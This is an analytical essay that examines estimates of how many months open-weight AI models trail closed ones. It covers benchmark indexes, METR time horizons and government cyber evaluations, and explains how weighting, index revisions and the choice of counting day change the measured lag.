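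Some of the difference may come from errors that lengthen the measured lag on private tests. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems, which could raise its models' scores so that the lag is measured from too early a date. The ARC Prize Foundation sends its private questions to companies' servers during testing, so they could leak. It sends them directly to the developers of closed models but uses outside hosts for open ones, so a leak would more likely help closed models. These errors could affect four of the eight private benchmarks, two from FrontierMath and two from ARC-AGI.

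Hosting problems also widen the difference between private and public tests. If every private score were as badly affected as gpt-oss-120b's, hosting alone could explain about half of the four-month difference. That is an extreme case, because Ihle, METR and Epoch AI know about the problem and testers can compare hosts. But the possible effect is large enough that the factor of two shouldn't be read as a measure of how much open developers train to the test.

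The private benchmarks also measure different skills from the public ones. All three benchmarks that the study classes as reasoning tests are private, and reasoning has the longest lag of the study's four categories, so the data can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of the subject. A benchmark with similar questions in a public half and a hidden half would be a much better test of whether secrecy matters.

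Ihle and a co-author speculate that open models are even further behind on real work than on private tests. Open and closed developers both train on tasks that a computer can check, which also make good benchmarks, but closed developers probably have more varied data and more feedback from business customers. The study doesn't test this, although the lag on real work would matter more to most users than any of the lags it measures.

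### How the spacing of thresholds weights the average

Rescaling a benchmark doesn't change the length of each clock, but it changes where evenly spaced thresholds fall, and so which clocks go into the average. Suppose closed models score 31% on 1 January, 34% on 1 May and 36% on 1 June, while open models stay below 30% until one scores 37% on 1 September.

| Thresholds | Clocks after counting each pair of models once, months | Average, months |
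|---|---|---|
| Every 10 points | 8 | 8 |
| Every 5 points | 8, 3 | 5.5 |
| Every 2 points | 8, 4, 3 | 5 |

The 5-point thresholds miss the May model because its score falls between two of them. Closer thresholds would catch more small improvements, but they would also add more data points that reflect only noise. Using more thresholds also gives a benchmark more weight in the overall trend, unless the analyst averages within each benchmark first. ARC-AGI-2 has closer thresholds, so it may count for more than it would with 5-point steps.

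Counting each clock once also gives long waits less weight than averaging over days. A benchmark on which Llama 3.1-405B matched GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 matched o1-preview would have clocks of 16 months and 4.3 months, which would count equally. If closed models improve through many small releases, each release can start its own clock, so that period gets more weight than if the same improvement had come in a single jump.

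The analysis by yaroslavvb weights lags differently and finds the opposite trend. It records one lag, measured on the day of release, for each open model that sets a record on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. It omits the longer lags for lower scores that the same model is also the first open model to pass, so its lags should tend to be shorter than those in the 17-benchmark study. They peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and had fallen to between 2 and 3.5 months by June 2026.

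The choice of index, as well as the weighting, helps explain why one lag was near its longest when the other was at its shortest. On the Artificial Analysis index, DeepSeek V3 matched Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024. On Epoch AI's index, its lag was only three and a half months. *How far do open weights trail the frontier* (2026) applies the one-lag-per-release method to Epoch AI's index and reports that the chart differs noticeably from one based on the Artificial Analysis index. If the lag falls from a peak on one index but not on another, that is weak evidence that open models have been catching up since the peak.

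## A forecast of parity for 3 December 2026 and the lag measured that day

In *Prediction*, Dborin (June 2026) fitted a straight line to the falling lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and extended it. The line reached zero around 3 December 2026, the forecast date for an open-weight model to draw level with the best closed ones.

Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, did not endorse this forecast and explained why the line might be misleading. On 3 December 2026, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days, though on a different index.

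### From a chart to a date

Dborin saw a version of the chart on Twitter and wanted to examine it. The chart showed the backward-looking lag on the Intelligence Index, which began to shrink around summer 2024 and was still shrinking in June 2026. The forecast date of 3 December 2026 is where the line of best fit crosses zero.

A straight line assumes that the lag keeps falling by the same amount every month, which requires open models to keep covering closed models' past progress faster than closed models made it. The line also continues past zero. If the lag falls by 0.4 months each month, the line puts open models about five months ahead of closed ones a year after they draw level, even though they would then have no closed model ahead of them to follow.

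The crossing date is also very sensitive to the latest data. The release-day lags that yaroslavvb measured on the same index include 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 in June. A straight line through the two DeepSeek lags reaches zero in mid-September 2026. Replacing V4 Pro with GLM-5.2, released less than two months later, moves the crossing more than six months, to late March 2027. A fit to all the data is less sensitive to any one release, but an exact day still implies far more precision than the method has.

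Dborin then repeated the analysis on 18 measures that Artificial Analysis publishes. He plotted the spread of the lags for each month and fitted a line to their average, which was almost flat at just under five months throughout. The lag on the coding index had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while most of the other lags had grown moderately. He concluded that, depending on the measure, one could predict parity by Christmas, a steady lag of five months, or perhaps a growing lag.

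### Why the index lag fell while the average stayed flat

The lag on a combined index is usually different from the average of the lags on its tests. Suppose that test i has weight wᵢ in the index, closed models gain fᵢ points a year on it, and open models are Lᵢ years behind. If the closed rate is steady, the score gap on that test is fᵢ × Lᵢ. Adding up the weighted gaps gives the gap on the index, and adding up the weighted rates gives the index's frontier rate. Dividing one by the other gives the lag:

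L = Σ wᵢfᵢLᵢ / Σ wᵢfᵢ.

Each test's influence on the lag is therefore proportional to its weight multiplied by how fast closed models are improving on it. If two tests have equal weights but closed models' scores rise three times as fast on one, that test has three times the influence.

For example, suppose coding makes up 25% of an index, and closed models gain 30 points a year on coding and 10 on everything else. The weighted rates are 0.25 × 30 = 7.5 and 0.75 × 10 = 7.5, so coding determines half of the lag. The table combines these rates with coding lags like the ones Dborin found. The rates, the lags on the other tests and the count of two coding measures out of 18 are invented.

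| | Coding lag, months | Lag on every other test, months | Lag on the index, months | Plain average of 18 measures, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 15 | 3.5 | 9.3 | 4.8 |
| End | 1.5 | 5 | 3.3 | 4.6 |

The lag on the index falls by six months even though open models have fallen further behind on everything except coding. The plain average hardly changes. Both results resemble the real ones, so Dborin's two charts are compatible, but the example can't prove that coding was the cause.

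Coding plausibly had a large influence on the real index. The version in use around June had nine tests, according to Artificial Analysis, and two of them, Terminal-Bench and SciCode, involve programming. Dborin also writes that a large part of models' total improvement has been in coding, and tests with fast improvement count most in the formula.

If coding was the main cause, the straight line was bound to fail eventually. A coding lag of 15 months can fall by 13 months, but a lag of one or two months can't fall much further unless open models take the lead. In the last row of the table, eliminating the coding lag would still leave the index lag at 2.5 months. Bringing the index lag to zero would also require open models to catch up on the other tests, where they had been falling behind.

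### The early end of the line

The Intelligence Index that yaroslavvb used, version 4.1, applies the same tests to models of every date, so older models' scores cluster near the bottom of the scale. On Humanity's Last Exam, one of the nine tests, the best score when the exam launched was 3%, according to Globaia, a website that charts AI progress.

In the formula above, a test on which closed models are not improving does not affect the lag. The early lags therefore depend mainly on the few tests that models could already partly do in 2024. The mix of skills behind the lag changes along the chart, although the official weights do not.

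Noise near the floor could have made the early lags too long or too short, and either error would strongly affect the forecast, because points at the ends of a trend line have the most influence on its slope. DeepSeek V3's lag, for example, was 9.8 months on this index but about 3.5 months on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A line from 3.5 months in December 2024 to GLM-5.2's 3.4 months in June 2026 would take at least half a century to reach zero. That line mixes two indexes, so it isn't a usable forecast, but it shows how much the slope can depend on one old comparison.

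A LessWrong user redrew the chart using Epoch AI's index and got a different result. The user thought the lag on the Artificial Analysis version collapsed strangely at the end, and suspected that this was because that version made no logistic assumption. Applying a logistic curve to the finished index scores would not change any lag, since the models would stay in the same order. Applying one to each test before combining the scores can change the order, because it changes how much each test counts. A rise from 1% to 3% is then worth 1.1 logits and a rise from 50% to 52% only 0.08, while a plain average counts them equally. The lack of a logistic step for each test may therefore explain the collapse, but the two indexes also use different tests.

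Some of the early decline in the lag may also be real without indicating convergence. It began soon after the closed frontier sped up in April 2024, and a speed-up can shorten the lag even if the score gap stays the same. For a constant 8-point gap, that effect would have ended in October 2024, so it can't explain why the lag kept falling until June 2026.

### The index changed before the forecast date

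Nobody could test the forecast on exactly the index it was made from, because Artificial Analysis replaced that version, with good reason. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* explains that Artificial Analysis had already dropped three saturated tests when it introduced version 4 in January 2026. On one of them, MMLU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had reached 90.1%.

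Three more updates followed in less than eight weeks:

| Date in 2026 | Version | Main changes to the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 4 September | 4.2 | Dropped GPQA Diamond as saturated; added AA-Briefcase (office projects) and GDP.pdf (questions about long documents) |
| 7 September | 4.3 | Replaced τ³-Banking with AutomationBench-AA; moved to Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
| 27 October | 5 | Dropped GDPval-AA, SciCode and AA-LCR; added FrontierCode 2.0 and Terminal-Bench-Science; revised three others |

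By the end of October, Artificial Analysis had dropped five of the nine tests in the June version and replaced the other four with newer versions. It also doubled the weight of private test material to 40% in version 4.2, to make the index harder to game (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and raised it to 60% in version 5. Ihle and a co-author had found longer lags for open-weight models on private tests, so the new weighting alone may have made open models look further behind than they did in June.

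Comparing scores from different benchmark versions is misleading, as Moonshot's models show. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) gives the company's July model a score of 57. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 55 on version 4.3.2 in October and 46 on version 5 a few days later. Plotted in order, these three scores would make Moonshot's models appear to be getting worse.

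Just before the switch to version 5, the forecast looked fairly good. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted on 23 October that the model had scored closer to the frontier than any previous open-weight or soon-to-be open-weight model. Only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58, was ahead of it, while Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon all had 53. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, thought it would almost certainly become the top open-weight model once Moonshot published the weights.

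Four days after Willison's post, new tests had widened the 3-point gap to 12 points. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on both versions, so the whole increase came from Kimi's 9-point drop. GPT-6 Astra rose from 53 to 57 and overtook Kimi, and such a change in the order of the models can alter the lag.

The results on individual tests show why the choice of tests mattered so much. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, the highest of any model Artificial Analysis had measured. A model that would soon be open-weight had therefore already passed the closed frontier on that test. But it scored 37% on HLE-Diamond, a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, against 68% for Claude Opus 5.5, and 34% on Terminal-Bench-Science, against 63% for GPT-6 Astra. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Terminal-Bench 4.0 counts for 10% of the total in version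 5, and the other two tests together count for 25%.

Version 5 also can't extend the June line. Globaia notes that Artificial Analysis re-scored only the newest models, so the index could no longer show progress since 2023. Globaia therefore switched its own chart to the Epoch Capabilities Index. Alongside version 5, Artificial Analysis launched the Progress Index, which it describes as a single consistent scale for comparing models released years apart. It uses item response theory, the kind of statistical method behind Epoch AI's index. Artificial Analysis now uses the Progress Index to chart open-weight against closed models over time on its *AI Trends* page.

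### What the measurement on 3 December shows

Raschka used the Progress Index for his comparison. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368, and Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier, on 1 September. Open-weight models were therefore 31 points and about three months behind.

This tests the June line only loosely, because a lag on one index can differ by months from a lag on another. Version 4.3.2 of the Intelligence Index allows a closer comparison, although its tests also differ from those in the June version. On that version, Claude Opus 5.5 was apparently the first closed model to reach Kimi's score of 55, since the other leading closed models scored 53. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* gives its score as 58, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) dates its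 release to 22 September. The lag was therefore 43 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November and 72 days on 3 December, if no better open-weight model appeared in between.

| Scale | Best open-weight score | Best closed score | Lag on 4 November, days | Lag on 3 December, days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index 4.3.2 (October scores) | 55 | 58 | 43 | 72 |
| Intelligence Index 5 (October scores) | 46 | 58 | Not available | Not available |
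| Progress Index 1 (December scores) | 337 | 368 | 64 | 93 |

A closed model is ahead on all three scales. Whether the lag is zero depends only on which model ranks first, so the failure of the forecast is much more certain than the size of any gap. Only an unusual set of tests would put Kimi first overall, though a set dominated by Terminal-Bench 4.0 might.

The two measured lags, 2.4 and 3.1 months, lie between the zero that the line predicted and the average of just under five months that Dborin found across 18 measures. They don't refute that flat average, because it gave equal weight to tests on which open models were far behind, and a combined index need not do so.

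Raschka also gives the lag on the day each of several major open-weight models came out: 71 days for Llama 3.1-405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The lag at Kimi K3.1 Pro's release was only a week shorter than at Llama 3.1-405B's, more than two years earlier. Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, came out on 1 December, two days before the forecast date, and was 175 days behind. Raschka selected these few models, so they are weak evidence about the trend, but the lags don't appear to be falling toward zero.

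### A month in which the lag grew and no score changed

Raschka's figures also show how the lag changes when frontiers move in steps. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 4 November, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms. The lag was 64 days that day and 93 days by 3 December, although neither Kimi's score nor that of Claude Fable 5.1, the closed model it matched, had changed. The lag grew by 29 days because that much time had passed since Kimi's release.

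Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, immediately widening the score gap to 31 points. The release did not change that day's lag of 69 days. Fable 5.2 will affect the lag only when an open-weight model scores higher than every closed model released before Fable 5.2.

When that happens, the lag could be very short even if the score gap is wide. Suppose Moonshot had released a slightly better model on 10 November, one that beat every closed model except Fable 5.2. The first closed model at its level, Fable 5.2, would have been one day old, so the lag would have been one day, even though the open model could have been as many as 30 points behind. A lag near zero can therefore mean either that the scores are close or that an open-weight release came just after a big closed one.

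This makes lags measured on release days rather erratic when closed models improve in large steps. If this imaginary model had been released on 10 November instead of 8 November, it would have trailed by up to 30 points instead of leading overall, while its lag would have gone from zero to one day.

### Choosing which day to count

The lag grows steadily between open-weight records and usually drops abruptly at each new one, so lags measured on the day of a record are the low points on a chart.

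If the lag is R days when one open-weight record comes out and the next arrives T days later, the lag averages R + T/2 days in between. From 4 November to 3 December, it averaged about 78 days, two weeks more than on release day. If the next open-weight record came on 4 February 2027, the lag would reach 156 days just before it and average 110 days over the three months, but a chart of release-day lags would show only the 64 days measured on 4 November.

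So release-day lags, like those that yaroslavvb plotted, should be lower than averages over days, like Epoch AI's estimate for early 2026, even if both use the same models and scores. The difference depends on how often open-weight records appear. If records became rarer while the release-day lag stayed at 64 days, users of open-weight models would spend more time far behind the frontier, but the release-day chart wouldn't show it.

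A release-day lag also needs a rule for which date counts as the release. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, 52 days after closed models reached its level on the Progress Index. That date is reasonable for comparing developers, because it is closer to when Moonshot had a working model. But nobody outside Moonshot could download the model for another 12 days, so the delay before open weights became available was 64 days.

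EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) instead treated the 93 days as the time Kimi took to catch up and as a sign that the gap was narrowing. But the figure includes the 29 days after Kimi had caught up with Fable 5.1. A single measurement also can't show that the gap was narrowing, and this one had been rising every day since the weights came out.

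To measure a trend, the analyst should apply the same rule to the whole period. Averaging over days has the advantage of including the latest, unfinished wait. On a release-day chart, Kimi's 64 days will remain the newest point until another open-weight model sets a record, however long that takes.

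## Task-length ratios turned into months: Mozilla's estimate from METR data

Mozilla estimated in September 2026 that open-weight models were about 4.4 months behind closed ones, based on the length of the tasks each could complete. Task length isn't capped at 100%, and it has roughly doubled at regular intervals, so the conversion to months starts from the ratio between two task lengths instead of a difference in points.

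### From a ratio to a number of months

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it should complete half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure for METR. They timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks, ran each model about eight times per task, and fitted this curve to each model's results:

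chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))),

where t is the task's length for a human, h is the model's horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The S-curve is the one in Epoch AI's index, except that METR takes a task's difficulty from human working times. GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds in 2019, and o3 had one of about 110 minutes in April 2025. The logarithm of the horizon rose in a nearly straight line between them, so the horizon doubled in a roughly constant time.

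If the closed horizon doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) in L months. When open models are L months behind, the ratio r between the two horizons is therefore 2^(L/D), and

L = D × log₂(r).

This is the earlier identity on a logarithmic scale, with the gap measured in doublings and the frontier gaining 1/D doublings a month.

Mozilla gives a task-length doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models and 3.9 months for open ones. Over the 4.4-month lag, closed models go through 4.4/5.5 = 0.8 doublings, which is a ratio of 2^0.8 = 1.74. This matches the ratio Mozilla reports, but Mozilla derived that ratio from the lag, so it isn't separate evidence for the lag.

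Using the open doubling time instead would give 2^(4.4/3.9), or about 2.2, the factor by which open models' own horizon grows in 4.4 months. The formula should use the closed doubling time because the lag is the time closed models took to get from the open models' present horizon to their own. The open doubling time is the right one for estimating how long open models would need to reach today's closed horizon. At 3.9 months per doubling, they would cover the 0.8 doublings in 3.1 months.

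Mozilla puts the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and dividing that by 1.74 gives a horizon of 6.9 hours for open models. It concludes that both open and closed models can do tasks under eight hours and that neither can do tasks over twelve. This wrongly treats the horizon as a cut-off. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

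The two kinds of model also differ less in their success rates on any one task than in their horizons, which differ by a factor of 1.74. In an analysis by METR (2026), Opus 4.6's success rate fell to 80% on tasks of a little over an hour. A curve through that point and its 12-hour horizon gives it about a 56% chance of completing an eight-hour task. A model with the same slope and a 6.9-hour horizon would have a 48% chance.

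Mozilla compares its 4.4 months with Epoch AI's average of four months, which depends on a lenient matching rule. Mozilla's calculation has no similar rule, so the six months Epoch AI found under its stricter rule is probably the fairer comparison.

Fitting trend lines, as Mozilla did, can give a different lag from matching individual models. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) applied both methods to Kimi K3 in July 2026. On Epoch AI's index, matching Kimi K3 to the American models just below and above it gave a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months, while the two countries' trend lines were 6.1 months apart. On the Artificial Analysis index, matching gave a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months, and the trend lines were 2.9 months apart. A trend line smooths out the steps between releases, but it gives little weight to a new model that breaks the trend.

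### One ratio, several doubling times

METR's estimates of the doubling time have shortened considerably since 2025. The table keeps the ratio at 1.74 and changes only the doubling time.

| Doubling time, months | METR estimate close to it | Lag, months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 207 days, for 2019 to early 2025 (published March 2025) | 5.6 |
| 5.5 | 165 days, since 2023, on the original tasks (published January 2026) | 4.4 |
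| 4 | 131 days, since 2023, on a revised set of tasks (published January 2026) | 3.2 |

Some of the decrease comes from using a more recent period. For models since 2024, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 109 days on the original tasks and 89 on the revised ones. At 89 days, a ratio of 1.74 converts to only 2.3 months.

The drop from 165 days to 131 has a different cause, METR's expansion of its suite from 170 tasks to 228. Both figures cover the period since 2023 and mostly the same models, but the new estimates were 35% and 57% lower for two versions of GPT-4 and 55% higher for GPT-5, which made the trend steeper.

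Mozilla cites this revised version of METR's data, but its doubling time for closed models, 5.5 months (167 days), is just above METR's interval of 107 to 161 days for the trend since 2023. Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction, so it may have used different models or a different start date. With METR's interval, a ratio of 1.74 corresponds to a lag of 2.8 to 4.2 months.

Revising the tasks also changes the ratios. GPT-5's horizon was 1.47 times o3's on the original tasks and 1.77 times on the revised ones. The two models were released 113 days apart. Converting each ratio with the doubling time from the same tasks gives 92 and 108 days, both fairly close to the real interval. Combining the new ratio with the old doubling time gives 136 days.

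Even on one set of tasks, a given ratio may be harder to gain at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

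METR's revised estimates put GPT-4's time horizon at about 3.5 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's at 60, so closed models crossed this easy stretch between 2023 and early 2025. A doubling time fitted to data since 2023 could therefore be too short for converting a ratio between 7-hour and 12-hour horizons. However, progress at the longer lengths has not slowed so far. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its measured horizon was almost two and a half times as long, which implies a doubling time of less than two months. At that pace, the 1.74 ratio would convert to a month and a half, but a rate estimated from two noisy measurements is unreliable.

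The pace could also slow again. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicts that doubling times will return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a large share of computing budgets and becomes harder to expand. The same ratio would then convert to 5.6 months, but only once the whole lookback window fell within the slower period.

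### What the unequal doubling times imply

If both of Mozilla's doubling times continued, open models would gain about 0.075 doublings a month on closed ones. Starting from 1 September 2026, they would close the 0.8-doubling gap in 10.7 months, in late July 2027. A year after that, open models' horizon would be almost twice as long as closed models'.

Extending the same lines backwards gives a lag of about 12.6 months in January 2025, since the lag falls by 0.41 months each month. Ihle and a co-author, whose 17 benchmarks included METR's horizons, found that the combined lag was shortest around that date and grew afterwards. A steady fall from more than a year doesn't fit well with the results of other tests, though the METR lag could have followed a different path from the average.

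METR has also measured very few open-weight models. Its log up to May 2026 lists DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, some Qwen models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking (added in November 2025). Mozilla's trend for open-weight models therefore probably depends on only a handful, the newest almost a year old by September 2026.

The two doubling times may differ mainly because they cover different periods. Most of these open models come from the recent years of fast progress, while a trend for closed models can include earlier, slower years. On METR's revised tasks, the frontier has doubled every 2.9 months since 2024, compared with Mozilla's 3.9 months for open models. With those two figures, the forecast reverses, and the lag grows by about a quarter of a month each month. A fair comparison would fit both trends over the same dates.

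The projected crossing date also varies between other scales. scaling01's trend lines for Chinese and American models cross in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never cross on Epoch AI's index.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical argument that the difference should go the other way. It compares developers who keep increasing their spending on computing power exponentially with developers on a constant budget. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms, but the first group's effective computing power grows faster. The gap between the groups eventually vanishes on a test with a maximum score, but the first group keeps its advantage on an unbounded measure such as the time horizon.

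If this argument applies to open and closed models, open models would have a longer doubling time, and both the ratio and the lag would grow. But open-weight developers do not have constant budgets. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek V4. The argument is a reason to doubt that open and closed models will converge on task length, but we can't derive the two growth rates from it.

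Even if open and closed models had equal doubling times, people could disagree about whether the gap was growing. If closed models went from 12 hours to 24 while open ones went from 6.9 to 13.8, the ratio and the lag would stay the same, but the difference in hours would double from 5.1 to 10.2. Those extra hours might matter to someone who wants to hand over the longest possible tasks, while someone who uses models only for one-hour tasks would see the two success rates converge.

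### One model's interval carried through to the lag

METR's estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours and explains that METR has few very long tasks and the suite is nearly saturated. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest problems, which left METR with little evidence for an upper limit. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the revised suite, only five have measured human times, and METR estimated the times for the rest.

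Each row of the table uses the same open horizon (6.9 hours) and closed doubling time (5.5 months), but a different estimate for Opus 4.6. The last two rows come from METR's March 2026 analysis.

| Estimate for Opus 4.6 | Horizon, hours | Ratio to the open model | Lag, months |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's central estimate | 12 | 1.74 | 4.4 |
| Lower end of the interval | 5.3 | 0.77 | −2.1 |
| Upper end of the interval | 66 | 9.6 | 17.9 |
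| If it never failed on tasks under 15 minutes | 9 | 1.30 | 2.1 |
| Using only METR's private tasks | 7.2 | 1.04 | 0.3 |

The negative lag means the open model is ahead, and closed models would need about two more months to reach it. The 9-hour row is the oddest, because making Opus 4.6 better at short tasks lowers its horizon. Occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length.

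The private-task row assumes that dropping the public tasks doesn't change the open model's horizon, which is reasonable because most models' horizons moved by only 5–10%. Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, mostly because it had done very well on five public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop only reflects how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. Dropping public tasks almost removes the closed model's lead here, whereas Ihle and a co-author found longer lags on private benchmarks.

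The range from −2.1 to 17.9 months exaggerates the uncertainty about the lag. Kwa and colleagues found that errors in horizons are highly correlated between models, because a sample of unusually easy tasks raises all of them. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor cancels in the ratio and leaves the doubling time unchanged. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that different ways of treating the human completion times changed doubling times by less than 10%, which would change a 4.4-month lag by less than half a month, although a systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

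The cancellation is incomplete near the top of the suite, where a shortage of hard tasks affects the strongest model most. An analyst can avoid part of that problem by finding the date when closed models first passed 6.9 hours, because that date does not depend on whether the leader's horizon is 12 hours or 66. It would still be unclear which model passed first. METR's January interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 2.8 to 12.2 hours, so that model may or may not have passed the threshold, and choosing Opus 4.6 instead would move the start date by two and a half months.

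In May 2026, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. METR's update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. If no closed model can do a task yet, there is no date from which to measure an open model's lag on it.

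Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, a ratio of 1.74 would correspond to a lag of 2.9 months. But the ratio comes from the older tasks, and the comparison of o3 with GPT-5 shows how a new task set can change the ratio. Updating Mozilla's estimate would require testing recent open-weight models on the new tasks too.

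## Cyber capability: a shrinking lag and its use as a warning time

In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones on cybersecurity tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Defenders may plan around this lag, so misreading it could be harmful. Closed models had made an unusually large jump in April, so the shorter lag doesn't by itself show that open models had come closer in capability.

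### Four months on short tasks, seven on long ones

AISI tested models on short tasks and on cyber ranges. There were 70 short, self-contained tasks. Someone with a technical background could typically solve the easiest 18, and the hardest 8 were for experts with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task, and AISI compared average success rates. A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model must carry out a long sequence of steps on its own. The range with published results, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI averaged each model's progress over ten runs.

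GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. On the cyber range, it got as far as Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months before GLM-5.2. The "4 to 7 months" figure therefore combines two results for one model and isn't a margin of error. AISI considers the cyber range result weaker evidence because it has few ranges.

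DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On the cyber range, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the strongest closed model of its time, so DeepSeek's lag there was probably more than seven months, which is outside the headline figure.

AISI calculates the lag by taking the open model's release date and subtracting that of the closed model that performed comparably, but it gives no numerical threshold for "comparably". The short-task matches stayed the same when AISI let models process 20 times as much text on a larger set of tasks. The 2025 figure comes from internal tests of open models released between January and September of that year, and AISI hasn't published the individual matches.

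American government testers agreed with the shorter estimate of the lag. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also matched the model's cyber capability to Opus 4.6, but matched its overall capability to GPT-5.2, from December 2025. By that comparison, the model was four months behind on cyber and six months behind overall.

### Six to seven months, counted to a later day

Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, a cybersecurity version of its Capabilities Index, combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks (Ho, 2026, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*). On 16 October 2026, Lee and Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the cyber capability closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier.

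Mantell and Stewart report a score of 160 for GLM-5.3, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and two models from April, GPT-5.5 (162) and Claude Mythos Preview (165). The closed leaders, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, have 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

The two estimates use different tests and different open models, and they stop counting on different days, so comparing them doesn't show whether the lag has stopped shrinking or even grown. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK*, a review of AI in software vulnerability research, that GLM-5.3 came out four months after Mythos Preview. That puts its release in August, so about two months of Epoch AI's lag built up after the release. If we stop counting at the release, as AISI does, the lag is four to five months.

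| Estimate | Open model | Closed match | Lag at open release, months | Lag in mid-October, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June) | Opus 4.6 (February) | 4 | – |
| AISI, range | GLM-5.2 (June) | Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Almost 7 | – |
| CAISI, cyber tests | GLM-5.2 (June) | Opus 4.6 (February) | 4 | – |
| Cyber ECI | GLM-5.3 (August) | March to April models | 4–5 | 6–7 |

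Other estimates of the cyber lag are longer. Lbath and colleagues found that open models trailed closed ones by about 8 months (5.4 to 10.0) across twelve security benchmarks. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports a lag of 5.7 months for GLM-5, an earlier model in the same series.

That study's results also depend heavily on the test settings. Rerunning GPT-5.3-Codex's failed tasks with a larger text budget raised its time horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. In the study, the time horizons of closed models released since 2024 doubled every 5.7 months, so the increase is equivalent to about ten months of frontier progress. Lag estimates from two studies with different budgets could easily differ by a few months even if the actual lag had not changed.

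### Did the score gap narrow as well?

AISI's own lag estimates, which fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months, are better evidence of a trend because the same institute made both. To tell whether the score gap also narrowed, we need to know how fast closed models improved during each lookback window.

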